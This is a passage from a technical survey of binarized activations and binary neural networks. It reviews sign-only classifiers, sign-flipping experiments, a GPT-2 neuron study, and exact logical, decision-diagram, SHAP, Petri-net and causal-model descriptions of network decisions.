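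The sign classifier can match the network's accuracy and still give different answers. If each is right on 80 of 100 images, they may disagree on anywhere from 0 to 40, depending on which mistakes each makes. The nearest-neighbour classifier also uses the training labels instead of the network's output weights, so its success shows only that the bits contain the information needed to classify the images.

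### Using the network's own weights

A more direct test keeps the output weights and removes the image-specific magnitudes. The network's score for class c is

f_c = Σ w_cj S_j M_j + b_c,

where S_j is the sign of neuron j in the last hidden layer, M_j its magnitude, w_cj the weight connecting it to class c, and b_c a bias. Göring and colleagues replaced each magnitude with the neuron's average magnitude for that sign. If a SiLU neuron's output averages 2.0 when positive and −0.1 when negative, the sign-only score uses one of these two values for every image. An actual output of 2.6 leaves a residual of 0.6, multiplied by the neuron's weight.

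In feedforward SiLU networks on SVHN with at least six layers and 64 neurons per layer, the sign-only scores gave the same answer as the full network on over 90% of test images. With one hidden layer, agreement was below 35% at every width. Agreement is better evidence than the equal error rates because it compares the answers image by image, but these results come mainly from one type of network.

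Göring and colleagues explain the agreement by comparing two quantities that grow at different rates. The margin is the predicted class's lead over a rival. If each of d neurons adds an average of m to the sign-only margin, the total is dm. The residuals vary in both directions, so if they are roughly independent they partly cancel, and their typical total is σ√d, where σ is the typical residual of one neuron. The ratio between the two is

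Z = dm / (σ√d) = (m/σ)√d.

With m = 0.05 and σ = 1, a layer of 100 neurons has a sign-only margin of 5 and a typical residual of 10, so the magnitudes can easily change the answer. With 10,000 neurons, the margin is 500 and the residual is 100. Depth makes the neurons' contributions favour the predicted class more consistently. With one hidden layer, the measured ratio stayed below 0.23 even at 4,096 neurons.

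They also prove that the share of images on which the two classifiers disagree is at most

(C − 1) × the average of 1/Z²,

where C is the number of classes and Z is the smallest ratio over all rival classes. For ten classes, a ratio of 10 on every image guarantees at most 9% disagreement, while a ratio of 3 guarantees nothing.

Measured ratios for the larger SiLU networks on CIFAR-10 were about 4 to 10, so the guarantee is often weak. For tanh networks the ratios were about 0.5, because "on" and "off" neurons have similar average magnitudes and their contributions largely cancel. The theorem is therefore not useful for tanh networks, even though the nearest-neighbour classifier worked well on them.

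The explanation of why width helps assumes that the residuals are at least approximately independent, though the theorem does not. If m and σ stayed fixed, widening a network from 64 to 4,096 neurons per layer would raise Z eightfold. In six-layer SiLU networks, Z rose only from about 4 to about 9.

The residuals also became more strongly correlated in wide networks. Their average correlation was at most 0.10 in networks with up to 256 neurons per layer, but reached about 0.6 in some with 512 or more. The explanation that random errors cancel is therefore least secure for the widest networks. Göring and colleagues attribute the stronger correlation to most neurons being almost always on or almost always off. Many of the bits in those networks must therefore carry little information.

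### Flipping signs and randomising magnitudes

Göring and colleagues changed the signs and the magnitudes separately to test what the network's calculation depends on. In one experiment, they flipped randomly chosen signs in every hidden layer, kept the magnitudes, and let the errors spread through the network. In the other, they replaced the magnitudes with random numbers and kept the signs from the original calculation.

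| Network and dataset | 20% of signs flipped | All magnitudes random, original signs enforced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, all four activation functions | About 10% accuracy | 93% to 95% accuracy |
| Feedforward, SVHN, tanh | About 10% accuracy | Loss of about 2 points |
| Feedforward, SVHN, SiLU | About 10% accuracy | Loss of about 32 points |
| Feedforward, SVHN, GELU | About 10% accuracy | Loss of about 34 points |
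| Feedforward, SVHN, ReLU | About 10% accuracy | Loss of about 36 points |

Random guessing on ten classes would be about 10% accurate. The contrast is large, especially for the ResNets, but the experiments treat errors differently.

Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 1, so the result is 2 and the neuron is on. If random magnitudes change the inputs to 0.5 and 1.2, the result is −0.7 and the neuron would normally switch off. The magnitude experiment keeps it on by enforcing the original sign, but in the sign-flipping experiment, each wrong value can cause more wrong signs in the next layer.

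Göring and colleagues chose this design deliberately, because without the correction, random magnitudes would change later signs and the experiment would no longer isolate the magnitudes. But changing later signs is one of the main ways magnitudes could matter in an ordinary network.

In a feedforward network, the correction also makes randomising the magnitudes in every hidden layer equivalent to randomising only those in the last one. Either way, the output layer receives the last hidden layer's original signs multiplied by new random numbers, so randomising the earlier layers cannot affect the result. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether earlier layers need magnitudes to calculate the correct signs.

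The size of the disturbance does not explain the contrast either. Flipping 20% of the signs in a long vector of numbers drawn from a bell curve around zero turns the vector by about 53°. Keeping the signs and drawing new magnitudes from the same curve turns it by about 50°. Real layer outputs do not follow this curve exactly, but the calculation suggests the two changes are similar in size at a single layer. Much of the difference in accuracy may come from letting the errors from flipped signs accumulate while repeatedly correcting the errors from new magnitudes.

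A stricter test reduces every layer's activations to bits and makes the network compute each later layer's signs from those bits. When Wu and colleagues did this with ordinary ReLU networks, accuracy collapsed on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and retraining the later weights recovered less than half of the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10. The networks were older and the conversion was crude, but the result is evidence against the idea that an ordinary network can discard activation magnitudes in every layer without losing much accuracy.

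The losses in the feedforward networks also need careful interpretation. An "off" ReLU neuron normally outputs 0, but multiplying its sign of −1 by a random magnitude gives a negative number, which ReLU never produces. SiLU and GELU neurons have a milder version of this problem, because their negative outputs are usually much smaller in magnitude than their positive ones. Tanh, whose outputs are symmetric around 0, lost almost nothing.

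The sign-only scores avoid this problem by giving each neuron its usual "on" and "off" values. They agreed with the full SiLU network on over 90% of images, while random magnitudes caused a drop of about 32 points. Most of that drop probably came from removing the neurons' typical values, which can be stored once for the whole network, rather than image-specific details.

According to Göring and colleagues, the ResNets are resilient because their shortcut connections preserve the sign structure when the signs are held fixed. Averaging each channel over the image before classification may also help, because it cancels some of the random variation.

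### Pushing same-class codes apart

A network could rely on signs and still give each training image an arbitrary code that doesn't help with new images. To test whether shared codes help a network generalise, Göring and colleagues added a penalty for overlap between the codes of images in the same class. The penalty uses the squared overlap of each pair's codes across all the hidden layers.

A steep sigmoid of the pre-activation replaced the hard bit, which has no useful slope. The sigmoid maps a pre-activation of 0.01 to 0.88 and one of −0.01 to 0.12. For tanh networks, the replacement was a steep tanh, which treats "on" and "off" symmetrically.

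An eight-layer SiLU network with 1,024 neurons per layer, trained on SVHN with the penalty, still reached 97% accuracy on the training images. However, its test accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with about 83% for a similar network trained normally. When each training image was matched with the five others whose codes were most similar to its own, only 34% of the matches on average belonged to the same class. ReLU and GELU networks behaved similarly, while tanh networks were partly resistant.

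Across feedforward networks of different sizes, accuracy on new images tended to be higher when similar codes more often belonged to the same class, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Together with the penalty experiment, this is good evidence that scattering a class's codes harms generalisation. The signs alone may not be responsible, however, because the penalty acts on the pre-activations and can also change the magnitudes and other properties of the network. An experiment that scattered the magnitudes while leaving the codes alone would help separate the effect of the signs from that of the magnitudes.

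### Which tokens need nonlinear processing?

All these experiments used small images, and Göring and colleagues leave language models to future work. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) studied GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Each of its 12 layers contains a feed-forward block that processes each token separately and has 3,072 GELU neurons.

Balogh first fitted a linear formula to each block's input and output. He used the part of the output that the formula could not reproduce to measure how much nonlinear processing a token received. He then selected eight neurons in the final layer whose firing rates changed with this measure and counted a neuron as on if its output exceeded 0.1. Finally, he compared predictions from these on/off values with predictions from the original values.

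| Prediction for each token | From eight bits | From eight continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| Is it among the 25% with the most nonlinear processing? | 79.2% accuracy | 78.8% accuracy |
| How large is the block's output? | R² = 0.22 | R² = 0.36 |

R² is the share of the variation that the predictions explain. The bits did as well as the continuous values at identifying the tokens that received the most nonlinear processing, but the continuous values held substantially more information about the size of the block's output.

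The yes-or-no result is weaker than it looks, because always answering "no" would be right about 75% of the time and both versions improved on that by only about four points. The bits did not contain more information than the values they came from, but they may have been easier to use, since logistic regression, the method used for both predictions, adds up weighted inputs and the bits supply a ready-made threshold. The result shows that binarising these eight neurons did little harm to a modest prediction. It does not show that the whole block makes binary decisions.

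Balogh also describes a switch-like arrangement in the final layer. Seven neurons are usually on, while another, number 2123, is on for 11.3% of tokens. Neuron 2123 is on 0.5% of the time when all seven are on and 94.7% of the time when all seven are off. An untrained copy of the model showed no such pattern.

He calls neuron 2123 and each of the seven 93% to 98% "mutually exclusive", but this figure depends heavily on how often the neurons fire. It is the number of tokens for which exactly one neuron of the pair is on, divided by the number for which at least one is on. If one neuron is on for most tokens and the other for few, the figure will be high even if the pair doesn't act as a switch. The first of the seven is on for 78.3% of all tokens, and for about 32% of the tokens for which neuron 2123 is on, which is a strong relationship but far from a strict either/or.

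The pattern tracks how much the final block matters to the model's predictions. Deleting the block's output raised perplexity by 10.1% for tokens with all seven neurons on and by 43.3% for tokens with all seven off. Switching off neuron 2123 alone changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, so its bit indicates which kind of processing is taking place, but the neuron does not control it.

Balogh labelled neurons with roles such as "subordinate clauses" after looking at the tokens that activated them most, but did not validate the labels independently. He found no comparable switching structure in layers 4 to 6. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, he looked at neurons with the same numbers as in the small model and found no clear pattern. Neuron numbers don't correspond across separately trained models, so this result is little evidence of whether larger models contain similar switches.

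### Using bits to analyse trained networks

Binarized activations may be useful for studying a network afterwards, even if the network needs the magnitudes to calculate an answer. Jamil (2025) argues in *Binarized activations for post-hoc interpretability and representation analysis in deep neural networks* that magnitudes mix whether a neuron takes part in a calculation with how strongly it responds, and that they are sensitive to rescaling.

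Comparing raw magnitudes between neurons in a ReLU network can be misleading, because a neuron can be rescaled without changing what the network computes. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its outputs become ten times larger, but the network's answers and the neuron's bit (whether it is active) stay the same. Differences in one neuron's magnitude across inputs may still matter.

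Jamil stored the outputs of ReLU layers as lists of bits, which made them 60 times smaller. She used the bits to rank channels by importance and to compare how efficiently different networks use their features. Her method Quant-CAM also uses the bits to produce a heat map of the image regions that influenced a prediction.

On ResNet-50, Quant-CAM outperformed Score-CAM, an established method that repeatedly alters the input, by 8% on a deletion test and 2% on an insertion test, and it took minutes rather than hours. A deletion test removes the highlighted pixels first and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls, while an insertion test adds them to a blank or blurred image and measures how quickly it rises. Good results on these tests mean that the map has found pixels that affect the network's answer, but not that a person looking at the map understands why they do.

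## Can a binary network's decisions be written out exactly as logic?

If a network's inputs and activations are all binary, it computes a fixed function from bits to bits, so an exact logical statement of its decisions always exists. The difficulty is its length. A single neuron with binary weights can be described in one line, but for whole networks, researchers have mostly had to keep the network small or cover only inputs close to one example. The resulting statements hold without exception for the inputs they cover, unlike the approximate rules that other methods learn from a network's hidden bits.

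### From batch normalisation to "at least m of n"

In a trained BNN, batch normalisation followed by a sign amounts to comparing the weighted sum with a threshold, as an earlier example showed. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, give the general formula. The neuron is on when

α(s + b − μ)/σ + γ ≥ 0,

where s is the weighted sum, b the bias, μ and σ the stored mean and standard deviation, α the learned scale and γ the learned shift. If α is positive, this is the same as s ≥ θ, with θ = μ − b − γσ/α. Since s = 2m − n for n inputs of which m match their weights, the condition becomes

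m ≥ (n + θ)/2, rounded up to a whole number.

The neuron in the earlier example had a threshold of 12, so with 100 inputs it is on when at least 56 of them match. A negative α reverses the inequality. If α were −1 instead of 1, the same neuron would be on when at least 46 inputs fail to match. If α is zero, the neuron's output is the same for every input.

Now take a neuron with five inputs, weights of +1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, and a threshold of 1. Since (5 + 1)/2 = 3, it is on when at least three of these conditions hold:

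- x₁ is +1;
- x₂ is +1;
- x₃ is −1;
- x₄ is +1;
- x₅ is −1.

A neuron that fires when at least three of five conditions hold can be written as ten if-then rules, one for each choice of three conditions. Every condition in each rule is necessary. A neuron that needs at least 50 of 100 conditions to hold would require about 10²⁹ rules. A computer printing a billion rules per second would take about three trillion years to list them.

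Counting matches works because every weight has the same size. In *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020) study step neurons with real-valued weights. One of their example neurons is on when 1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C is at least 0.52, where A, B and C are each 0 or 1. Checking all eight input combinations shows that this happens exactly when at least two of A, B and not-C are true. With more inputs and less similar weights, a neuron may not reduce to a simple count like this.

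### Decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one input at a time and ends at "yes" or "no". Unlike an ordinary decision tree, it merges two branches whenever the rest of the decision is the same for both.

For the five-input neuron, each step of the flowchart depends only on how many conditions have held and how many have failed. The flowchart ends at "on" once three have held and at "off" once three have failed. Before that, each count can be 0, 1 or 2, so nine question nodes are enough. In general, "at least k of n" needs k(n − k + 1) nodes. For 50 out of 100 this is 2,550, compared with about 10²⁹ if-then rules.

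A diagram this size is still tedious to read, but a computer can use it to answer questions that would otherwise require trying every input combination. For example, it can count the combinations that turn a neuron on by working backwards from the end points and adding up the counts at each node. The time this takes depends on the number of nodes rather than the number of possible combinations. The five-input neuron is on for 16 of its 32 input combinations.

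The diagram also provides minimal sufficient explanations, called prime-implicant or abductive explanations. Each is a set of input values that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are, and removing any value from the set would lose that guarantee. Suppose the five inputs are +1, −1, −1, +1 and +1. Only the three conditions for x₁, x₃ and x₄ hold. Fixing these three values guarantees that the neuron stays on, but fixing only two of them does not.

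Zhang and colleagues also look for essential features, the values shared by all inputs that receive a given answer. These values are necessary for the answer, whereas a minimal explanation is sufficient for it. The five-input neuron has no essential features, because any one condition can fail without changing the answer as long as the others hold.

Their program BDD4BNN covers a whole network by building a diagram for each neuron and combining the diagrams layer by layer. To save work, it considers only the binary codes that the previous layer can produce, so it would skip 001 in the three-neuron example. For the output, it compares each class with every other class. If the output weights are binary too, hidden neurons with the same weight for both classes cancel out, and the comparison is another "at least k" rule over the remaining neurons.

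The combined diagram can become very large because it may need separate nodes for different combinations of the neurons' match counts. If each neuron needs five matches, its count has six relevant values (0 to 4, and "5 or more"). Two neurons then have up to 36 combinations of counts, and ten neurons have about 60 million. Merging often makes the diagram much smaller than this. Its size also depends on the order of the questions, but finding the best order is a hard computational problem.

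### Three pixels that make a zero

Shi and colleagues compiled networks that each distinguished two handwritten digits in black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels. A 3-by-3 filter turned the image into a 7-by-7 grid of bits, a 2-by-2 filter reduced this to 3 by 3, and a final neuron read the nine remaining bits. They trained the networks with sigmoid activations, then replaced these with step functions and kept the real-valued weights. No neuron read more than nine inputs, which is probably why they could compile entire networks with 256 input pixels.

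The network for telling 0 from 1 was 98.74% accurate. Shi and colleagues compiled it into a 5,900-node sentential decision diagram, a more compact relative of the binary decision diagram. For one image of a 0, the shortest sufficient explanation consisted of three white pixels. If those pixels are white, the network classifies the image as a 0 whatever the values of the other 253.

This explanation is short and exact, but it doesn't describe what a zero looks like. Shi and colleagues showed this by filling in the pixels it leaves free to make an image that looked like a 1 but that the network classified as 0. They also made an image that looked like a 0 but was classified as 1, and found similar results for other pairs of digits. In their view, the network had learned which pixels best separate the training images rather than the difference between the two digits.

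The diagram also showed which pixels never affect the answer. Some were at the edges, where no filter reached them, but one block was near the middle. A neuron in the second layer took input from this block, but that neuron's output never affected the final decision. Testing a sample of images could only suggest, not prove, that a pixel has no effect.

Two networks trained to tell the digits 1 and 2 apart differed only in their random starting weights. Both were accurate, at 98.18% and 96.93%. But the minimum number of pixel flips needed to change the first network's answer averaged 11.77 over all 2²⁵⁶ possible images, compared with 3.62 for the second. Almost all of those images are random noise, so the test images are a better guide to practical robustness. On the test images, the averages were closer, at 4.47 and 2.61 flips.

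Shi and colleagues also measured how weight precision affects the diagram's size, using a single neuron that reads all 256 pixels. In the worst case, an exact diagram for a neuron with n real-valued weights has a size proportional to 2^(n/2), or 2¹²⁸ here. With whole-number weights, the bound is proportional to n times the sum of the absolute values of the weights and threshold, so each additional decimal digit of precision makes it about ten times larger. Neurons for telling 0 from 1 averaged about 97.8% accuracy with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. With five digits, all ten attempts to build the diagram ran out of memory, so binary activations alone do not guarantee a manageable exact description.

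### How large a network can a diagram cover?

Zhang and colleagues tested BDD4BNN on fully connected networks that classify all ten digits, using images they had shrunk and converted to black and white. Each run used one processor core and had a limit of eight hours. These are the results for diagrams that covered every possible input:

| Input pixels | Neurons in each hidden layer | Accuracy | Diagram nodes | Time |
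|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 20 | 12.23% | 288 | About 0 s |
| 16 | 32 | 28.63% | 18,864 | 0.78 s |
| 16 | 64, 32 | 25.14% | 17,636 | 28 s |
| 36 | 15, 10 | 27.12% | 152,830,875 | 10,925 s |
| 64 | 10 | 49.16% | – | Over 8 hours |

The largest network that BDD4BNN covered completely took three hours to process and classified only about a quarter of inputs correctly, so none of these complete descriptions represents a useful classifier. The networks that Shi and colleagues compiled were far more accurate, but their task was easier and each neuron received only a few inputs.

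BDD4BNN can handle larger networks if the diagram covers only images that differ from a chosen image by a few pixels. The next table shows average times over ten images.

| Input pixels | Neurons in each hidden layer | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels changed | Up to 4 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 73.25% | 0.25 s | 109 s | 17,811 s (5 of 10 timed out) |
| 100 | 100 | 75.16% | 0.65 s | 653 s | All ran out of memory |
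| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.23% | 5.5 s | 6.6 s | 238 s |
| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 86.95% | 12.4 s | 17 s | 11,058 s (1 of 10 timed out) |

Wider layers made the diagrams much harder to build, but adding layers did not always make them harder. Inserting a layer of 20 neurons into the network in the first row cut its time for four changed pixels from 109 to 45 seconds.

Whether a diagram is worth building depends on how many images it covers. Changing up to four of 100 pixels gives about four million images, and running such a small network on all of them would probably take less than the 653 seconds that the diagram took. With 784 pixels, up to four changes give about 16 billion images, and the diagram took only 6.6 seconds. Up to six changes give about 300 trillion images.

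The 784-pixel network with 88.23% accuracy classified eight of the ten test images correctly under every change of up to six pixels. It misclassified another image even without changes, and changing a single pixel could make it misclassify the last, a 1. When up to two pixels of that 1 were changed, every wrong answer was a 2. A simple search for a counterexample would stop at the first mistake, whereas the diagram counts all the mistakes by class.

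Zhang and colleagues compared these counts with those from NPAQ, an approximate method designed to stay within a chosen error range at least 80% of the time. NPAQ stayed within that range in only 89 of 115 cases (77%) and was between 5 and 1,340 times slower.

They also computed minimal explanations for an image of a 1, allowing only the top row of pixels to change. Some settings of that row guaranteed the prediction "2", and others guaranteed "5". An explanation is minimal if, when we free any one pixel in it, at least one setting of the free pixels changes the prediction. Zhang and colleagues make the stronger claim that changing any pixel in such an explanation would change the prediction, which is not always true. In the five-input neuron, for example, the conditions on x₁, x₂ and x₃ form a minimal explanation for an input that meets all five conditions, but flipping x₁ alone leaves four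 conditions met, so the neuron stays on.

These figures date from 2021 and describe one program, so they are not a fixed limit on what decision diagrams can handle.

### When are exact SHAP values feasible?

A minimal explanation lists inputs but doesn't say how much each one contributed. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, gives every input a share of the prediction. If n is the number of inputs, the share of input i is

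φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)].

The sum covers every set S of inputs other than i. V(S) is the network's average output when the inputs in S keep their actual values and the rest vary at random. The formula fixes the inputs at their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much V changes when input i is fixed.

In the five-input neuron, suppose "on" counts as 1, "off" counts as 0 and each input is equally likely to be −1 or +1. The average output is then 0.5. For the input +1, −1, −1, +1, +1, SHAP gives a share of about 0.27 to each of the three inputs that meet their conditions, and −0.15 to each of the other two, x₂ and x₅. These shares add up to 0.5, the difference between the actual output and the average. A minimal explanation includes only the inputs needed to guarantee the output, so it leaves out x₂ and x₅, because the neuron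 stays on whatever their values are as long as the other three are fixed.

With 100 inputs, the sum has about 6 × 10²⁹ terms for each input. For one binary neuron, we can group the terms by their number of matches, but this is not generally possible for a whole network. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) examine which properties of a BNN make exact SHAP values feasible to calculate. They prove three results:

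- With one hidden layer of unlimited width, the problem is already NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists for every case unless a widely believed conjecture is false.
- If the width is fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, however deep the network is.
- If both the width and the neurons' thresholds are small, exact values are efficient to calculate even with many inputs and layers.

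The threshold here is the number k in a neuron's "at least k" rule. Marzouk and colleagues describe limiting k as a form of sparsity, but a limit on k does not restrict how many connections a neuron has.

The method converts the network into a tensor train, a chain of small arrays. The conversion time is proportional to R^W times a polynomial in the depth and the number of inputs, where W is the width and R is the threshold. If W = 10 and R = 5, the first factor is about 10 million. If R rises to 50, it is about 10¹⁷. Because the width is in the exponent, the guarantee of polynomial time for a fixed width can be useless in practice. The 2016 MNIST network had 4,096 neurons in each hidden layer, which gives a factor of more than 10¹²⁰⁰ even with a threshold of 2.

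Binary weights do make some difference. Exact SHAP values are easy to calculate for a binary neuron, but earlier work had shown that they are hard to calculate even for a single sigmoid neuron with unrestricted weights. All these results concern the worst case, so a particular trained network may be easier to analyze than its width suggests. The results do fit the BDD4BNN timings, where wide layers were also the main obstacle.

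### Sugeno integrals

Several studies from 2026 translate binary networks into other exact forms. The Sugeno integral, which Baaj and Prade use to connect BNNs with if-then rules, comes from decision theory, where it combines several criteria into one score. For inputs between 0 and 1, it is

S(x) = max over all sets A of min(μ(A), the smallest xᵢ in A),

where μ(A) is the importance of meeting all the criteria in A together. For a binary neuron, each criterion is whether an input matches its weight. The importance of a set is 1 if it contains at least as many criteria as the neuron's threshold requires, and 0 otherwise. The integral is then 1 exactly when enough inputs match. For the five-input neuron, this one formula contains all ten if-then rules.

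Baaj and Prade extend the translation to later layers by giving each hidden neuron one criterion for being on and another for being off. For a class score in the last layer, the integral gives the share of hidden outputs that match their weights. With 100 hidden neurons, 70 matches and no bias, the share is 0.7 and the score is 2 × 70 − 100 = 40.

This form shows which rule turned a neuron on and how many inputs would have to change to turn it off. Testing the network's final answers would show neither, but the match count already gives the same information. If a neuron has 60 matches and needs 56, five of those matches must fail before it switches off. Baaj and Prade's largest worked example is a single neuron with four inputs, and they do not apply the method to a trained network. The translation may be more useful for neurons whose inputs interact in ways that a count cannot express, which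 they leave for future work.

### Petri nets

A Petri net represents a process as "places", which can hold tokens, and "transitions", which move tokens between places. A transition can occur only when all its input places hold a token. *From Constraints to Causality* (Chan, Tarraf and colleagues, 2026) turns each multiplication, addition and sign operation in a BNN into a set of transitions, one for each possible combination of values. A run of the Petri net therefore records the calculation step by step.

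Their trained example has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and becomes a Petri net with 66 places and 60 transitions. They checked that the Petri net gives the same answer as the original network for all four inputs, and that no order of operations can produce a wrong answer. Each check took less than a tenth of a second.

They then changed the second input from −1 to +1, which reversed the prediction, and compared the two runs:

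| Step | Inputs −1, −1 | Inputs −1, +1 |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden neuron | Sum 0, output +1 | Sum +2, output +1 |
| Second hidden neuron | Sum 0, output +1 | Sum −2, output −1 |
| Output neuron (both weights −1) | Sum −2, prediction −1 | Sum 0, prediction +1 |

Both hidden sums changed, but only the second neuron's output did, so the change in the prediction came through that neuron. Comparing only the network's inputs and outputs would show that the prediction had changed, but not where. In this example, printing the neurons' sums and outputs would also show where the two runs differ. The net has a clearer advantage when operations run at the same time, as they can in hardware, because it records which steps must finish before others can start.

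The example also shows why an exact description must specify what happens when a sum is zero. Chan and colleagues define the sign of zero as −1, but their worked example uses +1. Using −1 would reverse all four predictions.

The same research group had earlier tried to represent training as well, in *Eventizing Traditionally Opaque Binary Neural Networks as 1-safe Petri net Models* (Tarraf, Chan and colleagues, 2026). Their Petri net for a network of the same small size has 92,211 elements, counting places, transitions and the arrows between them. Most of these describe how to subtract 32-bit numbers one bit at a time when updating the weights. The group estimates that Petri nets for MNIST networks would need between 2.3 and 5.4 billion elements.

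That net passed its structural checks, including one that it can never get stuck. But its training loss began to differ from the reference network's at about the third pass over the data, and was roughly 10% lower after 100 passes. Tarraf and colleagues trace the discrepancy to the weight updates. The structural checks did not establish that the net performs the same calculation as the network, and it does not reproduce the network's training exactly.

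### Causal models of spiking networks

*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (Kar, Lorini and Masquelier, 2026) works with much larger networks. A spiking neuron adds its inputs to a running total over several time steps. When the total reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and the total returns to zero. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the inputs add up to 2 at the first step, 2 at the second and 1 at the third, the neuron fires at the second step and has a total of 1 after the third.

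One kind of causal model represents whether each neuron fires at each time step as a yes-or-no variable, with a logical equation for how it depends on other variables. The equations show which earlier events a firing depends on, including events at previous time steps, whereas an input-output check treats the whole sequence as one calculation.

Their networks have 784 input pixels, one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons, and 1 to 16 time steps. Networks with weights of 0 and 1 classified three MNIST digits with about 92% to 95% accuracy, and networks with weights of −1, 0 and 1 classified all ten digits with about 85% to 92% accuracy. These networks are far more useful classifiers than the ones BDD4BNN could describe completely.

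One reason for the difference is that Kar and colleagues explain one image at a time instead of building a diagram of every decision. They give the equations to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, and use it to find a minimal explanation for each image. A solver can do this by starting with all the pixels fixed and releasing them one by one. After each release, it checks whether any setting of the free pixels would change the answer, and if so, it fixes the pixel it just released. For a single time step, this takes at most 784 checks, although each check may be slow. The result does not provide the counts that a complete diagram can.

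Kar and colleagues emphasise that their method, unlike SHAP, guarantees that an explanation contains no completely irrelevant features. A pixel that never affects the output cannot belong to a minimal explanation, because the explanation would still be sufficient without it. The exact SHAP value of such a pixel, as Marzouk and colleagues define it, would also be zero. For these pixels, the guarantee is therefore an advantage only over approximate SHAP values, which people normally use for networks of this size.

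## Are binary hidden units easier for people to read?

A binary neuron turns on under an exact condition, but nothing in training forces that condition to match a concept people use. The best evidence that people can read binary units comes from very small networks built to be readable. Even in that work, the researchers judged readability themselves and did not test it with other people.

### Why two values do not give a neuron one meaning

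Suppose a network sorts pictures of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, and two binary neurons give these classes the codes 00, 01, 10 and 11. The first bit is on for cars and trucks, so we could call it "vehicle". The second is on for dogs and trucks, and there is no obvious name for that pair.

Assigning the codes differently doesn't solve this. Each bit has to be on for exactly two of the four classes, and there are only three ways to split four classes into two pairs. The two bits must use different splits to tell all four classes apart. Only one split separates animals from vehicles, so at least one bit always groups an animal with a vehicle, and in a third of the possible assignments both bits do.

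Four neurons with the codes 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001 would give each class its own bit, but that takes twice as many neurons as a two-bit code. Ten classes can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and most of those groups would have no name. Wu and colleagues found splits into unnamed groups like these in their ImageNet network.

A unit can also be understandable without being binary. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a bracket-counting unit with three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Reducing this unit to one bit would merge two of these states and make it less informative to a reader.

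Even a network that computes only a logical formula can have neurons with several meanings. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 binary inputs, one hidden layer of 16 ReLU neurons and a single output. The target formula divides the inputs into eight pairs, such as (x₃, x₁₁) and (x₀, x₄), and is true if both inputs in at least one pair are on.

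The network used overlapping groups of neurons to represent the pairs, although it had enough neurons to give each pair a neuron of its own. Adler and colleagues call each pair's group its code. The code for x₃ and x₁₁ consisted of neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Neuron 4 also belonged to the codes for three other pairs.

Each neuron in a code calculates roughly ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − b), which is positive only if both inputs are on. But neuron 4 adds the inputs from all four of its pairs, so it responds to x₃ and x₄ about as strongly as to x₃ and x₁₁, even though x₃ and x₄ are not a pair in the formula. If its eight weights for these inputs were equal and we ignored its other weights, its bit would mean "at least two of these eight inputs are on". Only four of the 28 possible pairs of these inputs are in the formula.

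The network gets the right answer by combining neurons. The codes for x₃ and x₄ overlap in only two neurons, while those for x₃ and x₁₁ overlap in all six. Neuron 3 also counts as evidence against the mismatched pair. The group of neurons therefore has a clear meaning that neuron 4 alone lacks.

Adler and colleagues suggest that training produces overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes with one neuron per pair, but they have not proved this. They could still read the formula from the weights by matching each input to the other input whose first-layer weights had the most similar sizes. This identified the pairs almost perfectly if the network had been trained on enough data, though it helped that they already knew the formula consisted of pairs. These were ReLU networks, so we can't infer from them how often binary neurons have several meanings, but a step function would not remove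 the overlap.

### Building a network one neuron at a time

One way to avoid long, obscure conditions is to keep the network very small. Leblanc and Germain do this for tables of data, where the task is to predict a number such as a house price. Their algorithm, BGN (Binary Greedy Network), builds a binary-activated network without gradient descent by repeating four steps:

1. **Choose the inputs.** Fit a linear formula to the target values using Lasso regression, a method that sets many of the weights to zero. In the experiments, each neuron could use at most two inputs.
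2. **Choose the threshold.** Sort the examples by the formula's output and try every place to divide them. Keep the division that makes the target values on each side as similar as possible.
3. **Set the output weight.** Choose the weight and bias so that the prediction on each side equals the average target there.
4. **Calculate the errors.** Subtract the predictions from the targets, and use what remains as the targets for the next neuron.

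For example, four neighbourhoods might have incomes of $20,000, $30,000, $60,000 and $80,000 and house prices of 1, 2, 4 and 5 (in hundreds of thousands of dollars). The best threshold lies between $30,000 and $60,000. The average prices on the two sides are 1.5 and 4.5, so the neuron's output of −1 or +1 gets a weight of 1.5 and the bias is 3. The remaining errors are −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the next neuron is fitted to these errors.

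A new neuron can make an older one redundant, so after each addition the algorithm removes neurons at random, one at a time, and fits a replacement for each. It keeps the replacement only if the training error falls. The algorithm stops adding neurons when the error on separate validation data no longer improves. It can then build another layer that takes the first layer's bits as inputs.

The choice of threshold comes from a lower bound on the training error. If n_c of the n training examples have the first-layer code c, then

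mean squared error ≥ Σ (n_c/n) × (variance of the targets with code c),

where the sum covers all the codes. Take the earlier pair of training examples that share a code and have targets of 2 and 4, and add two with another code that both have targets of 10. The variances are 1 and 0, so the error is at least 0.5. If a second layer merges the two codes, the four targets have a variance of 12.75 and the bound rises to that value. Later layers can raise the bound but never lower it, so a good first layer is essential.

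Leblanc and Germain compared BGN with four other ways of training binary-activated networks, trying several sizes for each. The table shows the test error and size of the network that did best in validation. The error is in different units in each row.

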